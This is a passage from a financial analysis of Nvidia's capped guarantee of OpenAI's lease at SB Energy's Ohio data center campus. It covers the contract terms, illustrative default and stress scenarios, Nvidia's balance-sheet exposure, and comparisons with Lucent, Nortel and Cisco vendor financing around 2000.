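| Terms for re-letting, selling, taking over or ending a lease | How long SB Energy has to search and what price it can accept |
| Length of the checking period, and the costs Nvidia pays during it | What Nvidia spends before any settlement |
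| Exceptions to the limit for each building | Which payments come on top |
| The credit rating that ends the guarantee | How close OpenAI is to releasing Nvidia |
| Three other events that end the guarantee | How else Nvidia might be released |
| A payment connected with leases that end before a building is ready | Who owes what for an unfinished building |
| Exceptions to Nvidia's exclusivity | Whether a tenant could install other chips |

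Nvidia states at the top of the document that the redacted information is confidential and "not material". This is standard wording for redacted contracts, but it is an odd description of the formula that determines what Nvidia owes.

The template also mentions a separate letter agreement between Nvidia and a party whose name is redacted. Nvidia gives the guarantee in return for what it gets under that letter, which it did not file. In its accounts, Nvidia reports that it receives exclusivity at the site in exchange for the guarantee. It is unknown whether Nvidia also receives a fee.

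### An invented example

Because of these gaps, any estimate of Nvidia's bill has to use assumed numbers. In this example, the nine guarantees are equal and total $105 billion, or about $11.7 billion each. OpenAI defaults on every phase at once, after each guarantee has shrunk by a quarter, leaving $8.75 billion guaranteed per phase. The example ignores running costs and anything Nvidia might recover from OpenAI.

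| | SB Energy recovers 70% | SB Energy recovers 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee remaining per phase | $8.75 billion | $8.75 billion |
| Recovered per phase | $6.1 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Nvidia pays per phase | $2.6 billion | $7 billion |
| Nvidia pays for all nine phases | About $24 billion | $63 billion |

A recovery of 70 percent is less pessimistic than it may sound, because an empty building loses money while its owner looks for a tenant. Suppose OpenAI's lease has 15 years left and the formula discounts future rent at 7 percent a year. A new tenant who pays 90 percent of OpenAI's rent but moves in two years after the default would bring the recovery to about 72 percent. One who pays a third of the rent and moves in four years after the default would bring it to about 21 percent.

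How much Nvidia owes also depends on when OpenAI fails. If OpenAI failed just after the ninth phase opened, with about $100 billion still guaranteed, Nvidia would owe about $30 billion at the higher recovery rate and $80 billion at the lower one.

OpenAI might instead stop paying for only three of the nine phases, in which case the bills in the table would fall to about $8 billion and $21 billion. That assumes a default on one lease doesn't count as a default on all of them, which depends on the terms of leases that aren't public.

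None of these cases reaches the $105 billion cap, so the cap is a poor guide to what a default would probably cost. Nvidia would owe close to that much only if OpenAI failed soon after the last phase opened and brand-new buildings with their own power supply were worth almost nothing.

### OpenAI's promise to pay Nvidia back

OpenAI has agreed to "reimburse and indemnify" Nvidia for anything it pays out. But Nvidia pays only if OpenAI is insolvent or has failed to pay its rent, so OpenAI would owe the reimbursement just when it has shown that it can't pay. State of AI was skeptical of the promise and said several news outlets had presented it as reassuring.

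State of AI is mostly right. If OpenAI goes bankrupt, Nvidia becomes one of many creditors. Under the template, Nvidia's claim ranks behind SB Energy's, and Nvidia must hand SB Energy any money it receives from OpenAI before it has paid the whole shortfall. The US Bankruptcy Code also limits a landlord's claim for future rent to between one and three years' worth, which may reduce what Nvidia can claim. If Nvidia had paid $63 billion and recovered a tenth, it would have lost about $57 billion.

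OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia is worth more if OpenAI stops paying rent while it still has money. OpenAI might abandon some of the Ohio buildings because it finds cheaper computing elsewhere or needs far less of it. Nvidia would then have to cover the gap between the old rent and the new one. Because the promise would require OpenAI to repay that amount, OpenAI would have little to gain by leaving.

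Most of the worry about the deal is that the tenant might be unable to pay, and the promise gives Nvidia very little protection in that case. It protects Nvidia reasonably well if the tenant can pay but refuses.

### Finding another tenant after OpenAI fails

Nvidia's more important protection is the value of the site. Huang argues that if OpenAI leaves, another cloud company, AI lab or business can take the space, because so many of them already use Nvidia's systems and software. Universal Asset Owners similarly argues that a finished campus with very high-voltage power lines is valuable to other tenants.

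State of AI accepts each step of Huang's argument but objects that the claim has to hold just after the best-known AI lab has failed to pay the rent on its main campus. Other AI companies might then be cutting back, and lenders might be wary of the whole industry. Traders use the term "wrong-way risk" for exposure that grows in the same circumstances that make the other party likely to default.

How much Nvidia would have to pay depends on why OpenAI fails. If competitors take its customers, total demand for computing could still be strong, and those competitors would need data centers to serve their new customers. Some of them showed interest in the Ohio site before OpenAI signed. A company might also buy OpenAI's business out of bankruptcy and keep the Ohio leases, because it would still need computers to serve ChatGPT's users. In either case, Nvidia could owe close to nothing.

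If OpenAI fails because AI earns much less than investors expected, its competitors will have the same problem. The companies that wanted the site during a shortage might not be willing to pay close to the guaranteed minimum for it. Recoveries would be closer to 20 percent than to 70 percent.

Even if only OpenAI failed, rents could fall for a while, because SB Energy would be looking for tenants at the same time as Oracle and the other companies that supply OpenAI with computing.

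A new tenant would need chips as well as a building. It might buy OpenAI's used chips cheaply, if their owners or lenders agreed to leave them in place. The template gives Nvidia the right to enter the buildings and repossess any equipment it owns there, which could include some of the chips.

State of AI probably overstates how hard it would be to find a tenant, because it describes a single company signing a 20-year lease on all 4.25 gigawatts in rural Ohio. The project has nine phases, so SB Energy could look for several tenants that each want a few hundred megawatts, which many more companies could afford.

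The contract also limits who could take over a lease after a default, which Huang doesn't mention. The buildings must use only Nvidia's systems for at least 20 years from the start of each lease, with exceptions that Nvidia blacked out. Unless an exception applies, neither Google nor Amazon could fill a building with its own AI chips, and they are two of the companies most likely to have the money for a large lease in a slump. Nvidia could waive the restriction, and would have a strong reason to if it faced a bill of $7 billion per building, but it would then be letting a competitor's chips into a site it had guaranteed in order to keep them out.

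State of AI points out that no campus of this kind has ever needed a replacement tenant, so there is no past recovery rate to go by. In the invented example, the recovery is 70 percent if OpenAI's own problems cause the default and 20 percent if an industry-wide slump does. If the two causes were equally likely, Nvidia's average bill would be about $43 billion. If three defaults in four came from a slump, it would be about $53 billion. An estimate that assumed the site would re-let as it might in 2026 would put the bill at $24 billion.

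## What a default would do to Nvidia's balance sheet

Paying $24 billion under the Ohio guarantee would take almost all the cash Nvidia generated in the July quarter of 2026. A default during an industry-wide slump could leave Nvidia owing $80 billion, more than it holds in cash, at a time when its sales would probably be falling.

### What Nvidia has to pay with

Nvidia's July quarter ended on 26 July, the day the Journal reported the proposed guarantee, so the accounts for that date are a fair measure of what the company could afford. Nvidia had $56.6 billion of cash and marketable debt securities, mostly US government bonds that it could sell quickly, and $33.4 billion of debt. Its shareholders' equity, the recorded value of everything it owned minus everything it owed, was $229 billion. That is roughly how much it could lose on paper before its equity was wiped out.

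The table gives each guarantee as a percentage of Nvidia's resources.

| Nvidia's resources | Amount | Signed guarantee ($105 billion cap) | Proposed guarantee ($250 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and marketable debt securities | $56.6 billion | 186% | 442% |
| Cash from operations over six months | $74.4 billion | 141% | 336% |
| Shareholders' equity | $229 billion | 46% | 109% |

Paying the proposed guarantee in full would have left Nvidia with more liabilities than assets on paper. That alone wouldn't have bankrupted it. Companies fail when they can't pay their bills when they come due, and investors still valued Nvidia at more than $4.7 trillion, far above its book value.

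Even the smaller guarantee, capped at 46 percent of Nvidia's equity, is a very large risk to take on one customer. International banking rules generally limit a large bank's exposure to a single borrower to 25 percent of its core capital. The comparison is unfair to Nvidia in one respect, because Nvidia earns money much faster than a bank. Its profit for the July quarter alone was $59.7 billion, or 26 percent of its equity, while a bank that earned 10 or 12 percent in a whole year would be doing quite well.

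Nvidia's cash is modest relative to its profits because it spends most of what it earns or returns it to shareholders. In the six months to July, its operations generated $69.9 billion after capital spending, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. The company paid shareholders $45.3 billion through buybacks and dividends and spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies. It also borrowed $25 billion in June. Without that borrowing, its holdings of cash and debt securities would have fallen from $49.7 billion in January to about $32 billion in July.

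Profit also doesn't arrive as cash right away. In the July quarter, Nvidia's operations produced $24.1 billion of cash, down from $50.3 billion the quarter before, even though profit rose slightly. Taxes were part of the reason. Customers also took longer to pay, 60 days on average instead of 45, because Nvidia had given some investment-grade customers more time on large orders. Those 15 days amount to about $16 billion of extra credit. This is a mild form of vendor financing, much safer than the Ohio guarantee because lenders consider these customers unlikely to default.

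Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended in October and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. That would raise its equity to roughly $266 billion, and the Ohio cap would equal about 39 percent of it. But Nvidia's guarantees for other partners grew faster than its equity. The totals in International Business Times imply that these guarantees rose from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months.

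### Half a trillion dollars of promises

The Ohio guarantee is one of many promises Nvidia has made about future payments. The promises in its August accounts total $530.5 billion, more than twice its equity. Only about a fifth of that total is guarantees, although a Tom's Hardware headline called all of it "financial guarantees." Nvidia's accounts also show that its supply commitments rose by $160 billion in one quarter, from $119 billion to $279 billion, while the headline put the rise at nearly $250 billion.

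| Promise at July 2026, plus the Ohio guarantee signed in August | Amount | What Nvidia gets, or when it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies and manufacturing capacity | $279 billion | Parts for products it expects to sell |
| Cloud services | $29 billion | Computing for its own research |
| Data center leases | $25 billion | Buildings for designing and testing its products |
| Investments in other companies | $25 billion | Shares, if certain conditions are met |
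| Capital spending | $8 billion | Equipment and infrastructure |
| Agreements with AI cloud companies | $36 billion | Pays for capacity that other customers don't take |
| Data center leases for other companies | $20 billion | Pays rent if it can't pass the leases on |
| Guarantees | $108.5 billion | Pays if a customer defaults |

The first five rows total $366 billion, and Nvidia gets something of its own in return for all of it. If it buys $10 billion of memory and sells it inside chips for $40 billion, it profits from the commitment. Nvidia can also cancel, reschedule or change some of its supply agreements before it places firm orders, though it may incur costs.

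The other three rows come to $164.5 billion and depend on how Nvidia's customers fare. Under the cloud agreements, for example, a cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia promises to rent the computing power. The cloud company can withdraw the capacity and sell it to someone else at a better price. Nvidia therefore pays most when nobody else wants the capacity, so these agreements resemble guarantees.

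The $530.5 billion total combines the full price of parts that Nvidia will probably resell at a profit with the maximum payout on guarantees that may cost it nothing. Nvidia would lose the whole amount only if every customer it supports failed and everything it bought was worthless, so the total is a poor estimate of what Nvidia will lose.

The supply commitments deserve more attention than they got during the argument over Ohio. Nvidia's cost of sales in the July quarter was $24.1 billion, so the $279 billion in commitments would cover nearly three years of sales at that rate. The company is betting that its business will keep growing, or at least not shrink, and if it is wrong, it will own a lot of memory that it can't use.

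Nvidia has lost money this way before. In early 2025 it took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a chip designed for China, after the US government restricted its export. The loss was small for Nvidia, but it came from one product and one country.

Nvidia's commitments kept growing in the autumn. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put supply commitments at $390 billion and total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. That total probably leaves out the guarantees, which were part of August's $530.5 billion. If it included them, commitments other than supply and guarantees would have had to fall from $143 billion to $32 billion in three months. The total comparable to August's is therefore more likely to be around $658 billion.

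### How the accounts treat a guarantee

Nvidia's balance sheet has a line called "Commitments and contingencies" with no amount beside it. The amounts are in the notes that follow.

Under US accounting rules, a company records a contingent liability once a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. If a loss is possible but not probable, the company describes it in the notes to its financial statements. Nvidia has recorded no liability for a shareholder class action, for example, because it considers a loss possible but not probable.

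A guarantor also generally has to record the value of its promise at the start, even if it never expects to pay. That value is roughly what an unrelated company would charge to make the same promise, and it is usually far below the maximum payout. A company that guarantees a $100 million loan might record $3 million.

Nvidia treated its earlier $3.5 billion of lease guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on someone else's ability to pay. It estimates their value every quarter, and any change raises or lowers its profit. In July, it described their value as "not significant". That is plausible for guarantees that shrink over five to seven years, especially since the partners have put $712 million in escrow, a fifth of the maximum. Nvidia mentions no escrow in its description of the Ohio guarantee. A fifth of that guarantee's maximum would be $21 billion.

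The Ohio guarantee is not on the July balance sheet because Nvidia signed it three weeks after the quarter ended. Nvidia described the agreement in the August notes on its commitments but did not specify whether it would account for it as a credit derivative or as an ordinary guarantee. Since each guarantee takes effect only when a lease begins, Nvidia may have little to record before 2028.

The choice between a credit derivative and an ordinary guarantee could affect Nvidia's reported profits long before a default. Assume again that Nvidia's expected loss is 2 percent a year of the amount still guaranteed, or about $21 billion over the life of the leases. If investors grew worried about OpenAI and expected 4 percent, the expected loss would double to $42 billion. The real figures would be somewhat lower, since money owed in 15 years is worth less today. With a credit derivative, Nvidia would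 have to report most of the increase as a loss, even though it had paid nothing. With an ordinary guarantee, Nvidia would update its own estimate of future losses, and its reported profits would probably fall more slowly.

SB Energy's borrowing will probably stay off Nvidia's balance sheet under either treatment. Nvidia leaves out the debts of companies it invests in but doesn't control, including some of the infrastructure companies it helps to finance. Its $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy, made after the July quarter, probably doesn't give it control.

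Nvidia's recorded debt does not include the guarantee, but adding the full $105 billion to that debt would overstate what Nvidia owes, at least while OpenAI is paying its rent.

### Why the losses would arrive together

Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's lease is a textbook case of wrong-way risk, because a default by OpenAI would both trigger claims on Nvidia and reduce the assets Nvidia has to pay them. An insurer would have a similar problem if it covered houses against flooding and invested all its savings in buildings along the same river.

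Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI has a 20 percent chance of defaulting at some point and the AI industry has a 20 percent chance of a severe slump. If the two events were unrelated, the chance of both would be 4 percent. But if a slump caused three quarters of OpenAI's possible defaults, it would be 15 percent. Nvidia would then be almost four times as likely to have to pay on the guarantee while its own business was shrinking, even though OpenAI was no more likely to default.

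A default would hurt Nvidia's sales most. OpenAI would stop buying chips, and a slump that ruined OpenAI would make other customers cut their orders too. Data centers provided 93 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter, so it has no other large business to make up the loss.

The shares Nvidia owns in other companies would also lose value. They were worth about $99 billion in July, or 43 percent of Nvidia's equity. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia had publicized nearly $50 billion of investments in leading AI labs. It also reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, called the company's investments in partners low-risk and high-reward. The "low-risk" description is hard to accept because the shares would fall in the same slump that made Nvidia's guarantees expensive.

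Nvidia couldn't count on selling those shares to pay SB Energy either. About half of them are in private companies. Nvidia held $47.7 billion of shares and similar securities in public companies, but temporary restrictions prevented it from selling $36.9 billion of them, so it could have sold about $11 billion in July. Most of those restrictions should end long before a default in Ohio could cost Nvidia anything, but share prices would presumably have fallen by the time it wanted to sell.

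Losses on Nvidia's private holdings could be slow to appear in its accounts. Nvidia records most of these holdings at what it paid and changes the value when a new deal sets a different price or when it sees clear signs of a loss. In a slump, AI companies might avoid raising money at lower prices for as long as they could, which could make Nvidia look healthier than it was.

Some customers might fail to pay for chips they had already received. Nvidia's customers owed it $63.1 billion in July, and five direct customers owed 70 percent of that. The largest owed about $14 billion. Many of these customers are manufacturers rather than AI labs. They build Nvidia's chips into systems for other companies, and could struggle to pay Nvidia if the final buyer canceled.

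Nvidia's supply commitments would make the effects of a default worse. A company can normally buy fewer parts when its sales fall, but Nvidia has agreed to buy many of its parts years ahead.

The damage would be much smaller if OpenAI lost its customers to competitors. Those competitors might need more chips, and some of Nvidia's shareholdings would probably gain value.

### A stress case

In this invented case, an industry-wide slump brings down OpenAI. It uses Nvidia's balance sheet and sales from July 2026, as if the company had stopped growing that month and saved nothing afterward. These are the other assumptions:

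- OpenAI defaults on all nine phases just after the last one opens. SB Energy recovers only 20 percent of the guaranteed value, and Nvidia pays $80 billion within a year.
- Nvidia's sales fall by half from their July-quarter rate of $385 billion a year, while its operating expenses stay at $34 billion.
- Nvidia has to pay for $88 billion of parts, about what it has committed to for each of the next two fiscal years. It can use only $48 billion of them, and the rest are worthless.
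- Customers fail to pay a tenth of what they owe.
- Nvidia pays $10 billion to support smaller cloud companies.
- Its shares in other companies lose 60 percent of their value.
- Nvidia stops buying back shares, paying dividends and investing in other companies.

| | Effect on cash | Effect on equity |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit on remaining sales | +$111 billion | +$111 billion |
| Ohio guarantee | −$80 billion | −$80 billion |
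| Parts it can't use | −$40 billion | −$40 billion |
| Customers' unpaid bills | −$6 billion | −$6 billion |
| Support for smaller cloud companies | −$10 billion | −$10 billion |
| Shares in other companies | $0 | −$59 billion |
| Total change | −$25 billion | −$84 billion |
| Left after one year | $32 billion | $145 billion |

Nvidia would survive a default but lose more than a third of its equity. It could withstand a 50 percent fall in sales because each chip sells for about four times what it costs to make and operating expenses are small compared with revenue. But if it kept paying its dividend of about $24 billion a year, it would have only about $7 billion left.

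The size of the guarantee makes a big difference to how deep a slump Nvidia could get through without borrowing. With the other assumptions unchanged, its cash would run out within the year at these falls in sales:

| Guarantee | Nvidia's payment | Fall in sales that uses up its cash |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 79% |
| Signed guarantee | $80 billion | 58% |
| Proposed guarantee | $190 billion | 30% |

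The estimated payment on the proposed guarantee assumes that Nvidia would owe the same proportion of the maximum, about 76 percent. If sales fell by half, Nvidia would be about $79 billion short and would have to borrow, sell its shares in other companies cheaply, or negotiate with suppliers. The proposed guarantee probably wouldn't have destroyed Nvidia by itself, but this shortfall is the strongest financial argument for having made it smaller.

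In this example, Nvidia loses the same amount of cash whether it sells half as many chips or the same number at half the price, because it has to pay for the parts either way. Each 1 percent of lost revenue therefore costs it about $3.8 billion in cash.

The stress case is too mild in some ways. It covers only one year, but a real slump could last longer, and Nvidia would still have parts to pay for. It also leaves out capital spending and debt repayments. The case is too harsh in other ways, because it ignores cash from customers paying their old bills. When sales halve, the amount that customers owe eventually halves too, which could bring in around $25 billion even after subtracting bills that are never paid. Nvidia could also wait up to a year before choosing what to do with each building, so it might not pay the whole $80 billion so soon.

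### The years before the first building opens

Nvidia can't owe anything on the Ohio guarantee yet. It expects the data center's first phase to be ready in its fiscal year 2029, which runs from about February 2028 to January 2029. If the nine guarantees are equal and OpenAI defaulted right after that phase opened, Nvidia would owe at most about $11.7 billion, or 5 percent of its July equity. Its exposure won't near its peak until the ninth phase opens, in about 2030.

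Nvidia should earn far more by then than the $80 billion it would have to pay in the stress case. It made about $54 billion in the July quarter, excluding gains on its shareholdings. Six more quarters like that would bring in $324 billion before fiscal 2029 begins, about four times the payment.

The timing of the supply commitments also helps. Of the $279 billion outstanding in July, $267 billion falls due by January 2029, before most of the Ohio buildings open. The largest payments for those parts therefore won't fall in the year when the guarantee is riskiest. But Nvidia keeps signing new supply agreements, and added about $111 billion in the October quarter, so it will presumably have large commitments in 2030 too.

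The reply also depends on Nvidia keeping some of its profits, and it has been keeping little of them. At the end of July, Nvidia had authority to buy back about $99 billion of its shares. Its board added $150 billion in September, and $227.3 billion remained at the end of October, more than twice the Ohio cap. If Nvidia spent all of that on buybacks before 2030, a good part of the profits its defenders point to would be gone.

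Nvidia's buyback authorization doesn't oblige it to buy shares, and it could stop at any time. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, so suspending buybacks and dividends for three quarters would free up about $84 billion at that rate. But Nvidia might stop too late. Companies usually feel most comfortable buying their own shares when business is good, which is when Nvidia would need to be saving for a slump.

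Nvidia could reduce the risk by holding cash against the guarantee as each phase opens. It has announced no such policy.

### How a lender might see it

Lenders often compare a company's debt with its annual earnings. Nvidia's $33.4 billion of debt in July equaled about seven weeks of operating profit at the July-quarter rate. If a rating agency cautiously counted the whole $105 billion Ohio cap as debt, the total would be $138 billion, or just over six months of operating profit. With the proposed guarantee, the total would have been about 13 months. Neither figure looks alarming on its own, because many companies with investment-grade ratings owe more than two years of profit.

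Those comparisons use profits from a boom. In the stress case, operating profit falls to $111 billion a year, so $138 billion of debt would equal 15 months of operating profit. Nvidia would still look able to pay, but a lender would worry more about how quickly the ratio had worsened and whether profits had stopped falling.

Nvidia could probably borrow to cover a payout. In June 2026, it sold bonds due in 2056 with an interest rate of 5.625 percent. Borrowing $80 billion at that rate would cost $4.5 billion a year in interest. Even at 8 percent, the interest would be $6.4 billion a year, which Nvidia could easily pay out of its stress-case profit. It also has a program for short-term borrowing of up to $25 billion and had used none of it in July. But short-term lenders are often the first to stop lending when a company is in trouble.

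Bond investors had already become a little warier by the July report. Nvidia estimated its debt was worth $31.4 billion on 26 July, $2 billion less than the amount in its accounts. About half that gap comes from older bonds that pay very low interest. The rest implies that the $25 billion of new bonds had lost roughly 4 percent of their value within weeks. Rising government bond yields probably explain much of the loss, but the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default had also risen that month.

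SB Energy's lenders also have reason to watch Nvidia's credit, because a slump that made OpenAI default would probably weaken Nvidia too. A lender that assumes the guarantor's finances are unrelated to OpenAI's will charge too little for the loan.

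## How far the comparison with telecom lending holds

In the late 1990s, telephone equipment makers lent customers billions of dollars to buy their products. Many of those customers were start-ups that went bankrupt when the boom ended, and the equipment makers lost much of the money. Critics often compare Nvidia with Lucent, the best known of these lenders.

*Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025), an article by a venture capital investor, compared Nvidia with Lucent in October 2025, before the Ohio deal. Tunguz updated it on 28 July 2026, two days after the Journal's report. He found striking similarities but thought Nvidia's customers were much stronger. His estimate that Nvidia's investments equaled 67 percent of its annual revenue is out of date because it includes the full $100 billion that Nvidia later cut to $30 billion.

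The Journal made the comparison on 25 August, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达的豪赌* (2026), a Chinese retelling of its article. The Journal concluded that Nvidia is far stronger than Lucent was but that its financing deals look riskier as they grow. Chris Caso, an analyst at Wolfe Research, said he would worry more if chip makers' backing became the main way to finance data centers. The article puts Nvidia's possible exposure at about $230 billion. More than half of that is the $125 billion Nvidia could owe if it gave the maximum support under its 10 August plan, but it has signed no such agreement.

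### What Lucent promised and what it lost

By September 2000, Lucent had promised its customers $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, according to its *Annual Report 2002* (2002). That was 28 percent of its $28.9 billion in sales for the year, excluding businesses it later separated. An earlier filing, quoted in Redfield's *Lucent Technologies Research Report* (2001), splits the total into $6.7 billion of credit and $1.4 billion of guarantees. Lucent therefore also backed its customers' borrowing from others, as Nvidia does now. Those guarantees had more than tripled in a year.

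Lucent could quickly turn a loan into revenue by giving a start-up a line of credit to buy its equipment and recording the purchase as a sale. If the customer had no other income, however, an accounting rule made Lucent wait to record the sale until the customer paid or an outsider bought the loan, according to RCR Wireless' *VENDORS UNDER CONSTRAINTS TO FUND CARRIERS*. Some of Lucent's sales therefore depended on other lenders' willingness to buy its loans.

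Some of these customers had hardly any business. Lucent gave Jato Communications, a Denver internet provider, a $50 million credit line in 1999, when Jato had revenue of $44,000 and lost more than $7 million, according to eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent*. Treasury & Risk (2002) reported that Lucent ignored warnings about its customers' credit because the loans kept Lucent's revenue growing at the double-digit rates Wall Street liked.

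Investors could see the size of Lucent's promises. Redfield, an accountant, read the figures in January 2001, wrote, "First glance, things look okay here," and rated the shares a strong buy for investors who could tolerate risk. Nvidia has also disclosed the cap on its Ohio guarantee, but Lucent's case shows that even an informed reader can misjudge such a figure.

Funding for telecom start-ups dried up in early 2001. Lucent's sales fell 26 percent that fiscal year and 42 percent the next. Meanwhile, its customers drew more of the credit it had promised them, so the loans and guarantees in use rose from about $2.1 billion to $3 billion in the year to September 2001.

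Lucent had hoped to sell many of its loans. In September 2000 it set up a trust with an outside partner to buy them, but five months later a cut to Lucent's credit rating stopped it from selling the trust any more loans. Lucent reported that by September 2002 the trust held about $350 million of loans to five borrowers, all of them in default.

Lucent set aside $2.2 billion for bad debts in fiscal 2001, and three borrowers, including the start-up phone company Winstar and the Australian phone company One.Tel, accounted for about 60 percent of it. Lucent had committed $2 billion to Winstar, then refused it a final $90 million and wrote off $700 million after Winstar went bankrupt, according to Tunguz.

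Over two years, Lucent recorded about $2.6 billion in losses on customer financing, nearly a third of what it had promised. Tunguz gives $3.5 billion, but that includes ordinary unpaid bills. The loss rate was much higher on the money customers had actually borrowed. By September 2002, Lucent had reserves of about $950 million against the $1.1 billion still outstanding.

The loans were only part of what ruined Lucent. In fiscal 2001, it took a $1.8 billion charge for them, 9 percent of its $19.9 billion pre-tax loss. It lost more on inventory than on the loans, and restructuring and write-downs cost it over $10 billion. Lucent blamed the fall in sales in its main business mostly on large phone companies cutting their spending, and less on customers in financial trouble. If Nvidia's case went the same way, spending cuts by Microsoft or Amazon could hurt Nvidia more than a default by OpenAI.

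Lucent also misstated its sales, which is a separate matter from its lending. According to Tunguz, the SEC accused it of manipulating $1.148 billion of revenue in fiscal 2000, including $452 million of equipment it had shipped to distributors who had not yet sold it. Lucent settled with the SEC in 2004. Its workforce eventually shrank to about a third of its original size, and in 2006 it merged with the French company Alcatel.

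### Nortel and Cisco

Nortel, Lucent's Canadian rival, had $5.2 billion of customer financing at the end of 2000, equal to 18 percent of its sales, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2001. Customers had not yet drawn about four fifths of it. Nortel's sales fell 37 percent in 2001, and it added about $1.1 billion to its provisions for customers who might not pay. At the end of 2002, it had provisions of $824 million against $1.12 billion of outstanding loans, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2003.

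The equipment and other assets of failed customers were often worth little. Nortel gave NETtel Communications $150 million in credit, and after NETtel went bankrupt, the highest bid for its assets was $21.4 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*.

During the boom, Nortel regularly passed its customer loans to outside lenders. In 2001 those lenders took far fewer, partly because the credit ratings of Nortel and its customers had fallen. Nvidia's plan to have Wall Street finance its customers carries a similar risk. Outside lenders may lend readily while those customers look healthy and stop when they don't. Nvidia would then have to lend more itself or lose the sales.

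Both companies cut back their lending after the crash. Lawrence Surtees, an analyst at IDC Canada, called the boom a time when "big, smart companies blew off business fundamentals", according to IT World Canada's *Telecom equipment giants rethink the value of vendor financing model*.

Cisco, which made internet equipment, was hurt less. Tunguz puts its promised customer loans at $2.4 billion, about 13 percent of its fiscal 2000 sales of roughly $19 billion. eWeek reported that by 2001 Cisco had offered $1.1 billion, mostly as leases. But it had extended $180 million to ICG Communications, which went bankrupt, and $75 million to Rhythms NetConnections, which was close to failing.

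Cisco could afford those losses. For the quarter to January 2001, it still reported a profit, along with about $4.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its larger problem was that demand collapsed after it had ordered parts for rapid growth, and that spring it took a charge of about $2.2 billion for excess inventory. Its shares lost more than 80% of their value between March 2000 and late 2002.

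Cisco is therefore a better guide than Lucent to what could happen to Nvidia's shareholders if the company stays sound. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent* that Burry also prefers the Cisco comparison.

### Nvidia beside Lucent

The table compares Lucent's promises at their peak with Nvidia's guarantees in August 2026, including the one for Ohio. Nvidia's sales and profit are its July-quarter figures multiplied by four, and the profit leaves out gains on its shareholdings.

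| | Lucent, September 2000 | Nvidia, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and guarantees | $8.1 billion | $108.5 billion |
| Share of a year's sales | 28% | 28% |
| Time to earn that much profit | 5.7 years | 6 months |
| Cash from operations | −$0.7 billion in a year | +$74.4 billion in six months |
| Type of exposure | 83% loans, 17% guarantees | Guarantees |
| Customers it backed | Mainly phone companies, many of them start-ups | OpenAI and smaller cloud companies |
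| Did the assets keep their value? | Mostly not | Unknown, as the Ohio buildings don't exist yet |

Relative to sales, Nvidia has promised as much as Lucent did. If the total includes the $56 billion of cloud agreements and leases that also depend on how well its customers do, Nvidia has promised more than Lucent, and its total rises to 43 percent of sales, or nine months of profit.

The main difference is that Nvidia's profit is much larger relative to its possible losses. If Nvidia lost the same share of its maximum Ohio guarantee as Lucent lost of the credit it promised customers, it would pay about $33 billion, or just under two months' profit. Lucent's losses equaled almost two years' profit at its 2000 level. Lucent also reduced its losses by canceling some of the credit before customers could use it, which Nvidia probably can't do once a lease begins. At the loss rate on Lucent's last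 remaining loans, Nvidia would pay about $90 billion, or five months' profit.

High profits can disappear quickly, however. Lucent kept 40.5 percent of its revenue after production costs in fiscal 2000 and 9.7 percent a year later. Nvidia keeps about 75 percent, so that share could fall much further before the company lost money.

A lease guarantee is also riskier per dollar than a loan for the supplier's own equipment. When Lucent lent a customer $100 to buy Lucent equipment and got nothing back, it lost the roughly $60 it had spent making the equipment. If Nvidia has to pay SB Energy $100, it loses the whole $100. But unlike Lucent, Nvidia should get cash for its equipment, the chips, unless it also lends OpenAI the money to buy them.

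The main similarity is that both companies concentrated their exposure in young, unprofitable customers. In August, OpenAI accounted for 97 percent of the amount Nvidia had guaranteed. *The Guarantor of Last Resort* (Sridharan and Raghavendra M.) reports that Nvidia expects about a quarter of its business next year to come from AI labs. Nvidia's growth is shifting toward customers with weaker credit. *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that sales to the largest cloud companies grew 13 percent from the previous quarter, while sales to other data center customers grew 25 percent.

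Tunguz's main argument against the comparison is that Nvidia's biggest customers are rich. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta generated a combined $451 billion in cash from operations in 2024. That cash makes them very unlikely to default, but they could still buy fewer chips. Lucent had strong customers too. AT&T and Verizon together provided 23 percent of its revenue in 2000. Lucent estimated that US companies running landline networks cut their capital spending by about 40 percent in its 2002 fiscal year.

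He also contrasts idle telecom networks with the shortage of AI computing that Microsoft and Amazon reported in 2025. The contrast is real, but he exaggerates it by claiming that fiber networks used less than 0.002 percent of their capacity. He adds that the fiber could become 60,000 times faster, and one divided by 60,000 is just under 0.002 percent. The figure therefore probably compares use with the fiber's theoretical capacity, not with the capacity of the installed equipment.

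### Why some seller finance lasts

Manufacturers have financed their customers for generations without ending up like Lucent. Cisco continued to do so after the crash, and it reported that customers owed it more than $9 billion under such arrangements in May 2021. Deere, which makes tractors and harvesters, has run a finance arm for decades.

Deere lends to so many farmers and contractors that no single default matters much. It can also repossess and resell a machine, and its borrowers usually pay off their loans faster than the machines lose value.

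Suppose a farmer buys a $500,000 harvester, pays 20 percent upfront and repays the rest in five equal yearly amounts. After two years, the farmer owes $240,000. If the harvester loses 15 percent of its value each year, it is worth about $361,000. Even if a bad market cuts the price by another 30 percent, the lender can sell it for about $253,000 and recover the full $240,000.

Aircraft makers have fewer customers, and airlines often go bankrupt. But an aircraft can fly to a new operator anywhere in the world, and US bankruptcy law generally lets a lender take it back after 60 days unless the airline catches up on its payments. Boeing also leaves most lending to banks and leasing companies, and its own finance arm mainly lends when other financing is unavailable.

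Finance arms can still get into trouble when they lend outside their usual business. GMAC, which General Motors founded to finance car buyers, needed a government rescue in 2008 largely because it had expanded into home mortgages.

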